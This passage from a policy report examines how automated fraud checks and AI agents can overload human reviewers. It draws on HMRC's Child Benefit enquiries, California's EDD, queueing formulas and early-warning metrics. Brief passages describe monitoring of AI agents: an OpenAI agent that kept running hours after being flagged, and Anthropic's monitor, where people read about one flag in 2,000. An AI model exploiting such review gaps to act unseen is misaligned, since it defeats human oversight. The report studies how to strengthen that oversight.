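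V × e × L ≤ C

where V is now the number of cases that arrive, e is the share that reach a person, and L is the staff time each of those takes. If the number of cases doubles, staff will have no more work as long as the agents halve e. That becomes harder if the cases left for people are the difficult ones, because L then rises.

The Commonwealth Bank has continued to automate, and its later figures support part of this case. Its new system uses an agent that works out what a customer wants and directs the request to a chatbot, a fixed procedure or a person. Tarre reports that about 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 ended with the problem resolved in the messaging channel. If the number of conversations doubled, the bank would need to raise this to 92.3% to keep the number of unresolved ones the same. The figure is the bank's own, covers only self-service messages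 and does not show how many customers had to return with the same problem.

Agents may also be able to filter the reports that AI produces. A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Even if there were only 2,000 findings, the projects received about one report for every 20. The pilot moved the filtering to the organisations that ran the tools, as curl's team would presumably prefer. Whether it saved work overall depends on how many staff hours the checking took.

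The case for letting agents check each other depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose one agent misses 10% of faulty decisions. If a second agent also misses 10%, independently of the first, 1% get through both. If the second misses half of the errors that the first missed, 5% get through. That is much worse than 1% but still half as many as with one agent, and the second check takes almost no staff time.

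Naito objects that someone must then check the AI checker. For routine work, checking a sample may be enough. If about 10% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 400 will usually measure the error rate to within three percentage points, whether the agents make ten thousand decisions or ten million. Sampling is less adequate in the fields Naito has in mind, such as patents and court filings, where a single error can do serious harm and the organisation needs to find it, not just estimate the number of errors.

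Curl's experience supports the optimists in one respect. The false reports that led the team to end its rewards in January had mostly stopped by spring, so the high error rate in early 2026 was a poor predictor of the rest of the year. A surge of accurate reports might also end by itself, because fixed flaws can't be reported again, though Stenberg's October slides showed no sign of this yet.

Agents are likely to do best at work that can be checked quickly. Reid and colleagues give this as one reason agents have advanced fastest in software, where a program can run the code and detect many errors. Some office work can also be checked this way, such as matching a payment to an invoice or an address to an official record. An agent that clears the simple claims will leave staff with more of the claims that no quick test can settle, such as whether an old injury still prevents someone from working.

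## Which design choices keep the work within what staff can handle?

Staff can handle only so many difficult cases a day. Whoever sets up a fraud check or an AI agent also decides how many of those cases staff receive, often without calculating the number.

### The staffing sum

Most screening software gives each case a risk score and flags every case above a threshold. As with an agent's output, staff can keep up only if

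flags per day × staff time per flag < staff time available per day

Suppose the software scores 4,000 claims a day, and staff have 60 hours a day for reviews that take half an hour each. They can review 120 flags a day, or 3% of claims. If the software flags the riskiest 2.5%, the reviews take 83% of their time, which leaves some spare time for busy days. If it flags the riskiest 3.5%, staff fall behind by 20 flags a day, and after ten working weeks 1,000 cases are waiting. The analyst who sets the threshold may think one percentage point is a small adjustment, so nobody should set a threshold without a staffing plan.

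Before HMRC expanded its travel-data checks on Child Benefit in August 2025, it had the figures to estimate how many enquiries its staff could handle. Fifteen investigators ran the pilot, and HMRC had funding for 180 new staff, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. The pilot's 3,656 enquiries over ten months averaged between five and six a week per investigator. At that pace, 180 people could handle about 1,000 a week.

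HMRC aimed to find 20,475 ineligible claims in the first year, which would have taken about 33,500 enquiries at the pilot's success rate. Over the eight months from August to March, that is about 960 a week. All 180 people would have been fully occupied, but they could just about have managed it. In October, however, HMRC opened more than 5,000 enquiries in a single week, which was more than they could handle.

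The estimate is rough because the investigators may have had other duties during the pilot, HMRC hired some of the 180 for other checks, and the rollout relied on temporary staff. HMRC later closed about 5,000 enquiries in a week, but only by asking for much less evidence. The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC reassess a scheme's risks, costs and benefits whenever its planned staff are unavailable.

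### Thresholds that move with the queue

A fixed threshold makes no allowance for how busy staff are. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, work out how a threshold should move. In their model, the software either decides a case itself or escalates it to a team of reviewers. It should escalate when

E > r + d

Here E is the expected cost of a mistake if the software decides, r is the cost of a review, and d is the cost of the delay that one more case causes for the rest of the queue.

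In the paper's numerical example, each case has a risk score s between 0 and 1, E is 50s² and r is 2. When the queue is so short that d is close to zero, the software escalates every case that scores above 0.2. If the queue grows until d is 6, only cases above 0.4 go to a person, and the software decides those between 0.2 and 0.4 itself.

Software can also become less reliable for a while, for instance when applicants start using a new form. In the worked example, this doubles E to 100s². If d stays at 6, the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.28, so staff see more cases while the software is making more mistakes. But the extra cases also lengthen the queue, and if that raises d to 14, the threshold returns to 0.4. Wang and Rachev therefore assume that the added risk outweighs the added delay when they prove that less reliable software should escalate more cases. They consider this typical of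 fields such as fraud and health care, where a missed case does far more harm than a late one.

No threshold can help if, on average, staff must review more cases than they can handle. Suppose an office receives 1,000 cases a day and staff can review 80. For safety, they must review 50 when the software works normally and 200 when it is unreliable. If it is unreliable one day in ten, staff need to review an average of 65 cases a day, and the queue stays finite. If it is unreliable more than one day in five, the average exceeds 80. The office must then hire people, turn cases away, allow unsafe decisions or let the queue grow without limit.

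A finite queue can still be long. Five unreliable days in a row would leave this office with 600 extra cases, which would take 20 working days to clear.

These are mathematical results, not field tests. Wang and Rachev also simulated a content-moderation team, in which the best moving threshold cost 26, 55% less than the fixed one's 58. But the fixed threshold seems to have been a poor choice. Staff had only 0.22 cases on hand on average, which implies that the software escalated about 3% of cases. With the simulation's inputs, the standard formula for several staff sharing a queue suggests that escalating 40% with a fixed threshold would have cost about 24. The simulation therefore gives no reliable estimate of how much an office would gain from a moving threshold.

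The model also assumes that reviewers never tire or make mistakes, and that the organisation knows at once when its software becomes unreliable. An office could still use a simple version, with one threshold for normal days and a higher one for busy days. Busy reviewers already let some drafts through unread, but with a written rule the organisation chooses which cases get less attention and can check the results later.

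But under this rule, two people with the same score may get different treatment on different days. Fraudsters who learned of the rule might also flood the office with claims to make a review less likely. The rule does not help where the law requires a person to decide, because the software cannot take over those cases however long the queue gets.

### HMRC's second rollout

When HMRC restarted its travel-data checks in March 2026, it reduced the number of enquiries and the work in each one. It put the payroll check back at the start and added other quick checks of its own records. These checks screened out parents who had opted out of payments because of a high income, children born after the trip, and families who were still eligible under international agreements. HMRC also excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. The travel data now included ferry and Channel Tunnel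 journeys, which the first rollout had left out.

The remaining families had less to do. The first letter had 15 questions, compared with 73 for European travellers in the first rollout, and most people could skip some of them. HMRC asked for travel records and bank statements but no longer for letters from a school and a doctor. It sent the long form only to people whose answers suggested they might qualify under the treaty on Britain's exit from the EU. From April, claimants could send their documents online.

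The biggest change was that HMRC kept paying claimants while it waited for their replies. Claimants had at least a month to reply before HMRC suspended payments, and those who missed that deadline had another month before a final decision. HMRC had already tried something similar at the end of October 2025, when it opened about 370 enquiries with a basic payroll check, a shorter letter and no immediate suspension.

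HMRC limited itself to 50 new enquiries a week at first and 100 from the second half of April. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff called and texted claimants to find out whether they understood the forms.

HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by 27 July, according to Marks, its chief executive. The slow start, at 100 a week, was meant to last until the end of June. If HMRC kept to that, it would have opened about 1,400 enquiries by then and about 700 a week in July, which is within the rough capacity of 1,000 a week.

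HMRC had closed only about 650 of the enquiries and had about 3,450 still open, but these figures do not show that staff were falling behind. With 700 new enquiries a week, each taking up to two months, Little's law predicts up to about 5,600 open enquiries in normal running.

Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, which Marks compares with 39% in the first rollout. Moving the payroll check may account for much of that improvement. Excluding the 5,327 people whom the check later cleared, about half of the first rollout's cases were also ineligible.

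The share may still rise. In the first rollout, it rose from 8% in December to 39% after HMRC closed the cases of people who had not replied. Marks did not say how many eligible families missed the first deadline this time and lost a payment, which would be the best test of the notice period.

### When no reviewer is free

When a case needs a person but all staff are busy, the system can deny the request, approve it or hold it until someone is available.

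*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) recommends refusing an AI agent's action when nobody responds in time to a request for approval. SARC is a design for building rules into the software that runs an agent, so that the agent cannot act without passing them. In one example, an agent needs a manager's approval to place a purchase order of €50,000 or more, and the software refuses the order if no manager responds within ten minutes. Besanson argues that if the software approved the order instead, human oversight would disappear whenever managers were overloaded.

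The average wait for a manager, by the standard formula that Besanson uses, is

W = P / (nμ − λ)

where n is the number of managers, μ is the number of orders each can review per hour, λ is the number of orders that arrive per hour, and P is the chance that a new order finds every manager busy.

Suppose two managers are on duty and each review takes six minutes on average:

| Orders per hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Share waiting more than 10 minutes |
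|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 3 minutes | 12% |
| 16 | 80% | 11 minutes | 37% |
| 18 | 90% | 26 minutes | 61% |

Besanson compares the average wait with the time limit, but many orders can be refused even when the average is acceptable. At 12 orders an hour, the average wait is a third of the limit, yet about one order in eight exceeds it. The real share would be somewhat lower because refused orders leave the queue, unless the agent submits them again. It is safer to choose the time limit and the number of managers based on the share of orders that would exceed the limit.

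If waits are too long, Besanson suggests adding staff or changing the rule for what needs approval. Helping the agent anticipate the rules also shortens waits, because it then makes fewer requests that need a person. At 18 orders an hour, halving those requests would cut the average wait to about a minute and a half, and adding a third manager would cut it to just under two minutes.

Denying a purchase order is usually safe because the company still has its money and the agent can ask again. Any harm from the delay falls mostly on the company, which can call in another manager if the order is urgent.

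When software needs staff approval for a decision about a benefit, an instruction to "deny if nobody answers" could protect one claimant and cut off another, depending on how a programmer worded the request. If the request is to stop a payment and no one is free to review it, denial lets the payment continue. Besanson seems to have something like this in mind for essential services, since the framework lists denials of service among the decisions that need a person. But if the request is to make a payment, denial locks out an entitled person, who gets no money until they appeal or apply again.

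HMRC chose to withhold payments during its first rollout, although its official Jonathan Athow later said that the travel data "should only be the start of an enquiry", according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. It suspended payments first partly to get people to respond. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal report that lists "prompting customers to contact us" as an expected effect of suspension. HMRC had some reason to do this, because few people had attended the telephone interviews it offered early in the pilot. The second rollout suspends payments only for people who ignore the first letter.

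A new claim is harder because there is no existing payment to continue. Approving every waiting claim, as Medicare's contractor in Ohio offered to do, avoids the queue but means paying claims that nobody has checked. Honest people have to wait if claims are held to prevent wrong payments. One compromise is to hold a claim only until a fixed date, then start regular payments but withhold any large backdated sum until someone has reviewed it.

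### Limits on new cases

An organisation that starts its own enquiries can limit how many it opens. In spring 2026, HMRC limited the number of new enquiries per week. A limit on the number open at once has the advantage of automatically slowing intake when staff close fewer cases.

Little's law gives a starting point for the limit on open enquiries. If HMRC could handle 1,000 enquiries a week in 2025 and each took about six weeks, including the month claimants had to reply, it should have had no more than 6,000 open at once. It had 5,252 open in the week of 22 September and 8,668 a week later. A limit of 6,000 would have postponed about 16,000 of the 23,794 enquiries. Going by the final results, more than 9,000 of those postponed enquiries involved eligible families, who would have kept their payments while HMRC corrected the process.

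A limit works best if the organisation raises it only after seeing how earlier cases turn out. HMRC doubled its weekly intake in the second half of April 2026, about seven weeks after the restart. Claimants who never replied had two months before a final decision, so none of those cases could have reached one by then. HMRC did have some earlier evidence from its quality checks and phone calls, and 100 enquiries a week was still a small number, but raising a limit this early would be much riskier with thousands.

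Limits are less suitable for claims from the public. Pausing new applications, as California's EDD did for two weeks in 2020, gives staff time to work on old claims, but people with new claims have to wait without being counted in the official backlog.

### Stopping rules

A *stopping rule* sets out in advance what will make the organisation pause the automated check and who may restart it. HMRC had no such rule in 2025. It expected calls to increase as it opened more enquiries, so staff had no agreed way to tell a normal increase from a warning.

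Suppose HMRC had decided to stop opening enquiries if weekly calls exceeded 10% of open enquiries for two weeks in a row. Calls reached 13% in the week of 29 September and 12% the next week, so HMRC would have stopped on about 12 October. It opened nearly 10,600 enquiries after that date. The 10% threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, and a stricter rule might have stopped the scheme in August over a few dozen calls. But a false alarm would only have briefly paused a scheme that was meant to run for five years.

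Someone also has to be willing to act on the rule. The first rollout had no senior official in charge, but a group led by a director now oversees the checks and decides when to increase the number of cases.

Stopping early matters most where repeat calls could keep the backlog growing after the check has stopped.

### Restoring access in bulk

A system that can suspend thousands of payments at once should also be able to restore them at once, as HMRC did in autumn 2025 for the 5,327 families who passed its simplified payroll check.

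To be able to restore payments in bulk, an organisation must record which payments it stops, when and why, so that it can find everyone affected by a faulty check. EDD could not do this reliably because it kept no central list of the cards it had frozen. The organisation also needs a second source of evidence that it can use without contacting people, and a named official who can approve the restoration.

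Restoring payments risks paying some ineligible people too. If 5% of the 5,327 families were ineligible and had two children, paying them for another year would cost about £620,000. An organisation can reduce this risk by resuming a payment immediately but keeping the enquiry open until someone has time to finish it.

### Practising the work by hand

Bulk restoration may depend on software that is not working, so the organisation also needs a manual fallback. The same staffing calculation applies here, using the slower pace of manual work. If staff can complete only a tenth of the usual cases by hand, managers need to decide beforehand which cases to handle first. A benefits office might start with people who have no other income and leave changes of address until the software is back.

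The plan should also be simple enough for the staff who will be there to carry out. A short exercise would probably have shown HMRC that its temporary staff needed an easier payroll check. A similar exercise would probably have shown the air traffic company NATS that staff at its second control centre had never learned to enter a full flight plan.

An office could practise by working without its software for half a day every three months. That is two days a year, or just under 1% of working time, and staff would still complete some cases. The exercise would show how many cases an hour they can handle without the software, which managers need to know for the plan. The argument for rehearsal rests mainly on what went wrong without it, since there is little direct evidence comparing offices that rehearse with those that do not.

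### How much fraud gets through

All of these choices let some fraud or error through. A higher threshold leaves more bad claims unflagged, a month's notice means another month of payments to ineligible families, and a limit on enquiries leaves suspicious cases uninvestigated. People who defend strict checks can fairly point out that this is public money and that some of it will never be recovered.

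But a looser threshold should be compared with what an overloaded office would catch under a strict one, which may be less than the fraud it flags. In the earlier example, staff can review 120 flags a day. Suppose 30% of the riskiest 100 claims are fraudulent and 10% of the next 40. An office that flags only the first 100 reviews them all and finds 30 frauds a day. An office that flags all 140 flags 34 frauds, but staff can review only 120 claims, and if they take them in order of arrival, they find about 29. The stricter setting catches slightly less fraud and produces a growing backlog. It stops more fraud only if the office withholds payment from everyone who is waiting, most of whom are honest.

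A month's Child Benefit for two children is about £195. At that rate, giving a month's notice before stopping payments to the roughly 9,300 people HMRC found ineligible in the first rollout would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3% of the £60 million it says it saved. The same notice would have let most of the 14,400 eligible claimants keep their payments.

Slow processing can cost much more. If 39% of the roughly 14,700 matches that HMRC postponed were ineligible families with two children, delaying all the matches by a week would cost nearly £260,000. At 700 enquiries a week, HMRC would finish in 21 weeks and lose about £2.7 million. At 100 a week, it would take almost three years and lose about £19 million. A low weekly limit is an inexpensive precaution at the start, but would be expensive to keep.

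Marks says HMRC may look at a longer period of travel history to make up for lower savings than planned, with safeguards against asking about absences from before a claim began. That would produce more flags, so HMRC would need to redo its staffing calculation.

Whether to pay people during a check also depends on how many of the flags are correct. Let p be the share of flagged people who are ineligible, and suppose that paying and withholding would last equally long. Count £1 lost for good as 1, and £1 temporarily withheld from an entitled family as k. Paying during the check is better if

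k > p / (1 − p)

In HMRC's first rollout, p was 39%, so paying was better if k was above 0.64. In the pilot, p was 61%, which raised that threshold to about 1.6, and HMRC treated the pilot's high success rate as support for suspending payments first. Among the suspected fake medical providers in California, about 96% failed to verify their identity. That put the threshold at 24, so immediate suspension was clearly right.

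The value of k is a matter of judgement. It should be high for a family that depends on the payment for food or rent, and lower for someone with savings who will get the money in a few weeks. The case for paying is also stronger when the organisation can recover money paid wrongly. It has better reason to hold a large one-off payment, such as a tax refund or months of backdated benefit, if it has enough staff to finish the check soon.

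## Which measurements give early warning?

An organisation that stops payments while it checks them needs to know every week whether it is finishing the checks. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC tracked how many claims proved eligible or ineligible and how much money it had saved during its first rollout, but it had no direct measures or targets for claimants' experience. It could count complaints only across all its Child Benefit checks, and that total did not rise even as thousands of eligible families lost their payments.

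### Why the usual figures can look good

Most organisations that automate casework report the software's accuracy, the number of cases flagged, the money saved and the average handling time. All four can stay level or improve while the process stalls.

Accuracy measures single decisions, not the size of the backlog. Software that is right about 95% of cases is equally accurate whether ten people are waiting or ten thousand. When a check creates more work than staff can do, the number of flags rises, and the office can report that rise as a success. Reported savings can mislead in the same way. If an office counts every stopped payment as savings until someone proves otherwise, the total grows as the queue slows down.

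Average handling time measures how long staff work on a case, so it excludes the time the case spends waiting. It also usually leaves out errors that come back later or go to another team. Bartolucci and Vivo recommend recording all the staff time each case takes, including rework, and reporting how widely that time varies as well as its average, since a few very long cases can lengthen the queue.

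### Six measures of a stalling process

| Measure | How to compute it | Bad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flags cleared against flags raised | Flags finished in a week, divided by flags raised | Below 100% for several weeks |
| Age of the oldest cases | Days since the oldest open case arrived, and the age that 5% of open cases exceed | Rises by close to seven days every week |
| Share of flags reversed | Flags that proved wrong, divided by flags decided | Well above the pilot's rate, or much higher in one region or group |
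| Repeat contacts per open case | Calls, complaints and duplicate applications from people with an open case, divided by open cases | Rises for two or three weeks in a row |
| Time to restore access | Days from the stopped payment to the restored one, counting people who are still locked out | Half the people locked out in a given week are still waiting at the target date |
| Cases no one owns | Open cases with no named person or team responsible for the next step | Any number that keeps growing |

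The first measure needs adjusting if claimants are given time to reply to a flag. An office that gives them a month cannot clear most of this week's flags this week, so it should compare the flags it clears now with those it raised about a month ago.

The age of the oldest open case is informative because it drops only when someone finishes that case. In an office that keeps up, it rises and falls. If it rises by seven days every week, staff are leaving the hardest cases alone, even if they clear hundreds of others.

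Time to restore access is understated if the measurement ends when someone starts reviewing the case. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. A measure that ended when the review began would have recorded 18 minutes. A benefits office could make the same mistake by measuring only until it opens a claimant's letter.

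Cases that no one owns are the hardest to count, often because two teams each think the other has them. An organisation can find these cases by comparing what one team has sent with what the next has received. Staff at California's EDD passed on fraud reports by email. When the California State Auditor tried to trace two of these reports, the unit that should have received them could not find either email and could show a review of only one report.

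### Are reviewers still reading?

If reviewers approve cases without reading them, every measure in the table may look healthy. Flags get cleared quickly, nothing grows old and few decisions are reversed. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers can be overloaded in this way long before any visible failure, and recommend that organisations track six indicators of their workload:

- the age of cases waiting for approval
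- approvals per hour
- the time spent on each decision
- the share of cases that reviewers escalate
- the override rate, which is the share of the software's decisions that reviewers change
- the share of planted errors that reviewers catch

They also recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance, with separate limits for high-risk and low-risk cases. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the flow of cases, pause the less important agents or add reviewers.

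For some of these indicators, simple division can reveal a problem. A reviewer who needs 15 minutes to check a draft properly can approve at most 32 in an eight-hour day. If the log shows 90 approvals in a day, the reviewer spent an average of at most five minutes and 20 seconds on each. That may be fine for simple cases, but it is a reason to examine the reviews.

The override rate is harder to interpret. If it falls from 8% to 2%, the software may be making fewer mistakes, or the reviewers may have stopped noticing them. To help tell these apart, the organisation can put cases with known mistakes into the approval queue, without telling reviewers which ones they are, and count how many they catch. It must make sure that a missed test case never leads to a real payment or refusal.

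Other fields have for years mixed test cases with known answers into real work. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the US Transportation Security Administration inserts images of fictitious weapons into airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the tester knows but the laboratory does not, alongside patient samples.

The test does not need many cases. Suppose reviewers normally catch 90% of planted errors, and the organisation plants 20 a week. They would then catch 14 or fewer in only about one week in 90. If their true rate had dropped to 60%, they would catch 14 or fewer in about seven weeks out of eight. Even one week at or below 14 is therefore good evidence that something has changed, although it does not show whether the reason is overload, boredom or too much trust in the software.

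Reid and colleagues suggest a way to isolate the effect of workload. The organisation gives people plenty of time to examine some past cases, then puts the same cases through the normal queue and compares the results.

Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer supports the idea that planted errors measure how much a reviewer checks. The reviewer caught a third of the planted errors when it could look up only one figure in a brief, and all of them when it looked up all nine. Human reviewers, though, can look directly at an error and still miss it.

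Pistillo and colleagues note that tests with planted errors probably overstate how much reviewers catch in normal work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The planted errors may also be unlike real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information instead of inserting something false. A benefits office should therefore also plant claims that lack a necessary document. The test also needs some correct claims, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

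### Six weeks on an invented dashboard

Suppose a benefits office stops a claimant's payment as soon as its software flags the claim. The claimant has a week to send documents, so staff start reviewing each week's flags the following week, oldest first. A review takes an hour, and staff have 600 hours a week. At first the software raises 500 flags a week, 40% of them wrong. In week 3 the office widens the criteria, which adds 300 flags a week, 80% of them wrong. If a case is still open after the week its review was due, the claimant calls once a week, and each call takes ten minutes.

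| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags raised | 500 | 500 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Flags cleared | 500 | 500 | 500 | 600 | 567 | 528 |
| Average handling time (minutes) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Cleared, as a share of flags raised that week | 100% | 100% | 63% | 75% | 71% | 66% |
| Cleared, as a share of flags raised the week before | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 71% | 66% |
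| Oldest open case (days) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Share of decided flags reversed | 40% | 40% | 40% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Average time to restore access (days) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Overdue cases that no one has taken on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 433 | 705 |
| Repeat calls per 100 open cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 35 |

The comparison with the same week's flags changes first, in week 3, but that change alone could be a false alarm. If the office had raised 600 flags a week instead of 800, the figure would have dipped to 83% for one week and then returned to 100%, because staff can review 600 a week. The comparison with the previous week's flags allows for the time claimants have to reply, but it doesn't change until week 4, when four other measures also change. Repeat calls rise only in week 5, once people have been waiting too long.

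A manager who looked only at the usual figures would see more flags, a steady handling time and more cases cleared in weeks 4 to 6 than before. If each claimant receives £100 a week, the payments on hold rise from £50,000 to about £150,000 a week, which could easily be mistaken for a saving.

The later the office notices the problem, the longer the backlog takes to clear. If the office turned off the check at the end of week 3, staff would need about a week and a half to clear the open cases. If it waited until the end of week 6, they would need just over three weeks.

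Which measure changes first depends on what goes wrong. If the software became less accurate without raising more flags, the share of flags reversed would rise first, and the other measures might not change at all. If people call the office as soon as a payment fails to arrive, calls could rise first.

### Would they have warned anyone?

HMRC's weekly figures on its Child Benefit checks, which the National Audit Office published, contained a warning about a month before HMRC realised in mid-October 2025 that it had to act. HMRC opened 650 enquiries in the first two weeks, up to 10 August, and gave claimants a month to reply. By 14 September it had closed 244 enquiries in total, so at least 406 of the first 650 were still open after the month was up. In the week beginning 15 September, HMRC opened 1,438 enquiries, five times as many as the week before, and closed about 155.

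Cases were taking longer than a month, which was a good reason to wait before opening more, even though staff had not necessarily fallen behind. Calls per open enquiry, which could have triggered a stopping rule, rose sharply only about two weeks later.

HMRC could not have used the time taken to restore access as an early warning, because it did not have the data. The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC's measures and targets cover claimants' experience as well as the results of its checks.

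Tracking cases that no one was responsible for would have given California its first warning in July 2020. That month, EDD's only post for receiving and assessing fraud reports from the public became vacant, when hundreds of reports were already arriving each day. Filling the post would not have been enough, because even 200 reports a day, at five minutes each, would take nearly 17 hours. By November, more than 77,000 reports were waiting, many of them probably from victims of identity theft.

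The same measure would have revealed a problem with the debit cards before the freeze in late September. Bank of America sent EDD a list of almost 66,000 suspicious accounts to review in mid-July and another of more than 150,000 in early September. EDD could not show the California State Auditor that it had answered either request. With a log of unanswered requests, EDD could have seen about two months before the freeze that the first was overdue.

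After the cards were frozen, the time to restore access would have shown a problem within days, provided that EDD counted people who were still waiting. If EDD had averaged the wait only for people whose access had been restored, it would have had no figure until it verified the first claimants five weeks later, and that figure would have covered fewer than 1% of the frozen accounts.

According to an audit passage quoted by GovTech, EDD recorded why people called but had not begun to analyse the reasons. It also did not track first-call resolution, the share of callers who get their question answered on the first call. The California State Auditor (2021) recommended reviewing that figure at least once a month.

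For Social Security's three-day hold, the useful figure was the number of phone claims completed each week. The first week's count was bound to be low, so the first fair reading would have come from the second week, which ended on 25 April 2025, two weeks before Evangelista's memo.

None of these measures would have warned NATS, because its systems stopped within seconds, with no growing queue beforehand.

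### How the measures mislead

An office can clear cases without deciding them. HMRC counts people who never reply as ineligible, so when many people miss a deadline, it appears to be getting more work done.

A change in the rules can have the same effect on a backlog. During the pandemic, EDD gave claimants up to 120 days to return the form confirming they were still eligible. In January 2021 it cut this to 30 days, and over 250,000 claims dropped out of the count on its public dashboard, the California State Auditor found. The backlog appeared to shrink even though staff hadn't decided any of those claims. There was a case for leaving them out, since EDD could do nothing until the claimants replied. EDD has since changed its dashboards to show the claims waiting for EDD itself, especially those more than 21 days old, according to its *Our Audit Progress Report*.

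Software can also clear flags that no person has seen. Pistillo and colleagues report that monitoring software at Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them after other software has filtered and summarised the rest. If the company counted every filtered flag as cleared, the total would look excellent even though people had read one flag in 2,000. Anthropic has said it did not extensively test the summaries and the human review, though the filtering may well be accurate. Pistillo and colleagues recommend a separate count of the flags that software resolves. A benefits office could likewise report separate totals for cases decided on evidence, cases closed because nobody replied and cases closed by software.

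Average processing time can fall while the slowest cases get slower. Suppose 90% of cases take 5 days and the other 10% take 60, for an average of 10.5 days. New software cuts the easy cases to 2 days, but staff put off the hard ones, which now take 75. The average falls to 9.3 days, although one person in ten waits 15 days longer. Reporting the age that 5% of cases exceed would reveal this. That figure should include open cases, because an average of finished cases leaves out any that never close.

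The share of flags reversed can mislead early on if some kinds of case finish faster than others. At HMRC, staff had confirmed 93% of the eligible claimants by the end of December 2025 but only 10% of the ineligible ones. Among the cases finished by then, more than nine flags in ten were wrong, but the final figure was about six in ten. Waiting until nearly all the flags from a given week are settled makes the measure more accurate but slower.

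Call figures can mislead in the opposite direction. HMRC's figures cover only the calls it handled, so they leave out people who could not get through. This measure will improve if an office stops answering its phones, so offices should count attempted calls instead.

### What the law requires

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use AI systems classed as high-risk to monitor them according to the supplier's instructions, keep their automatic logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents. These organisations must also assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Article 72 requires suppliers to collect data on how these systems perform in use.

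These duties do not yet apply. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The list includes credit scoring but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud, so a bank's filter for freezing accounts would probably be exempt from these duties.

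The two articles don't directly require anyone to measure delay or backlog. They could require it indirectly, because the user must follow the supplier's instructions. If a supplier wrote that the system is safe only while flagged cases are reviewed within five days, the user would have to monitor review times. But suppliers have little reason to include such a condition, since it would make their product harder to sell.

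In the United States, the main rules for federal agencies' use of AI are in memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. They cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, including their access to important government services. The memorandum gave agencies a year to introduce minimum practices. Agencies must test the AI and assess its likely impact before using it, then monitor it for harm and for changes in the system, its data or how they use it. Such monitoring might have caught HMRC's unnoticed change from one year of travel data to five.

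The memorandum comes closer than the AI Act to regulating delay because it requires agencies to give people affected by a decision access to "timely" human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. But it sets no time limit and does not require agencies to measure how long reviews take or how many people are waiting. It also does not apply to state agencies such as EDD or to private banks.

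An agency with accurate software could therefore meet the federal monitoring rules even while its queue grows every week. Where other rules set a deadline, it may cover only one stage. WISeR's companies, for example, have 72 hours to answer each request.
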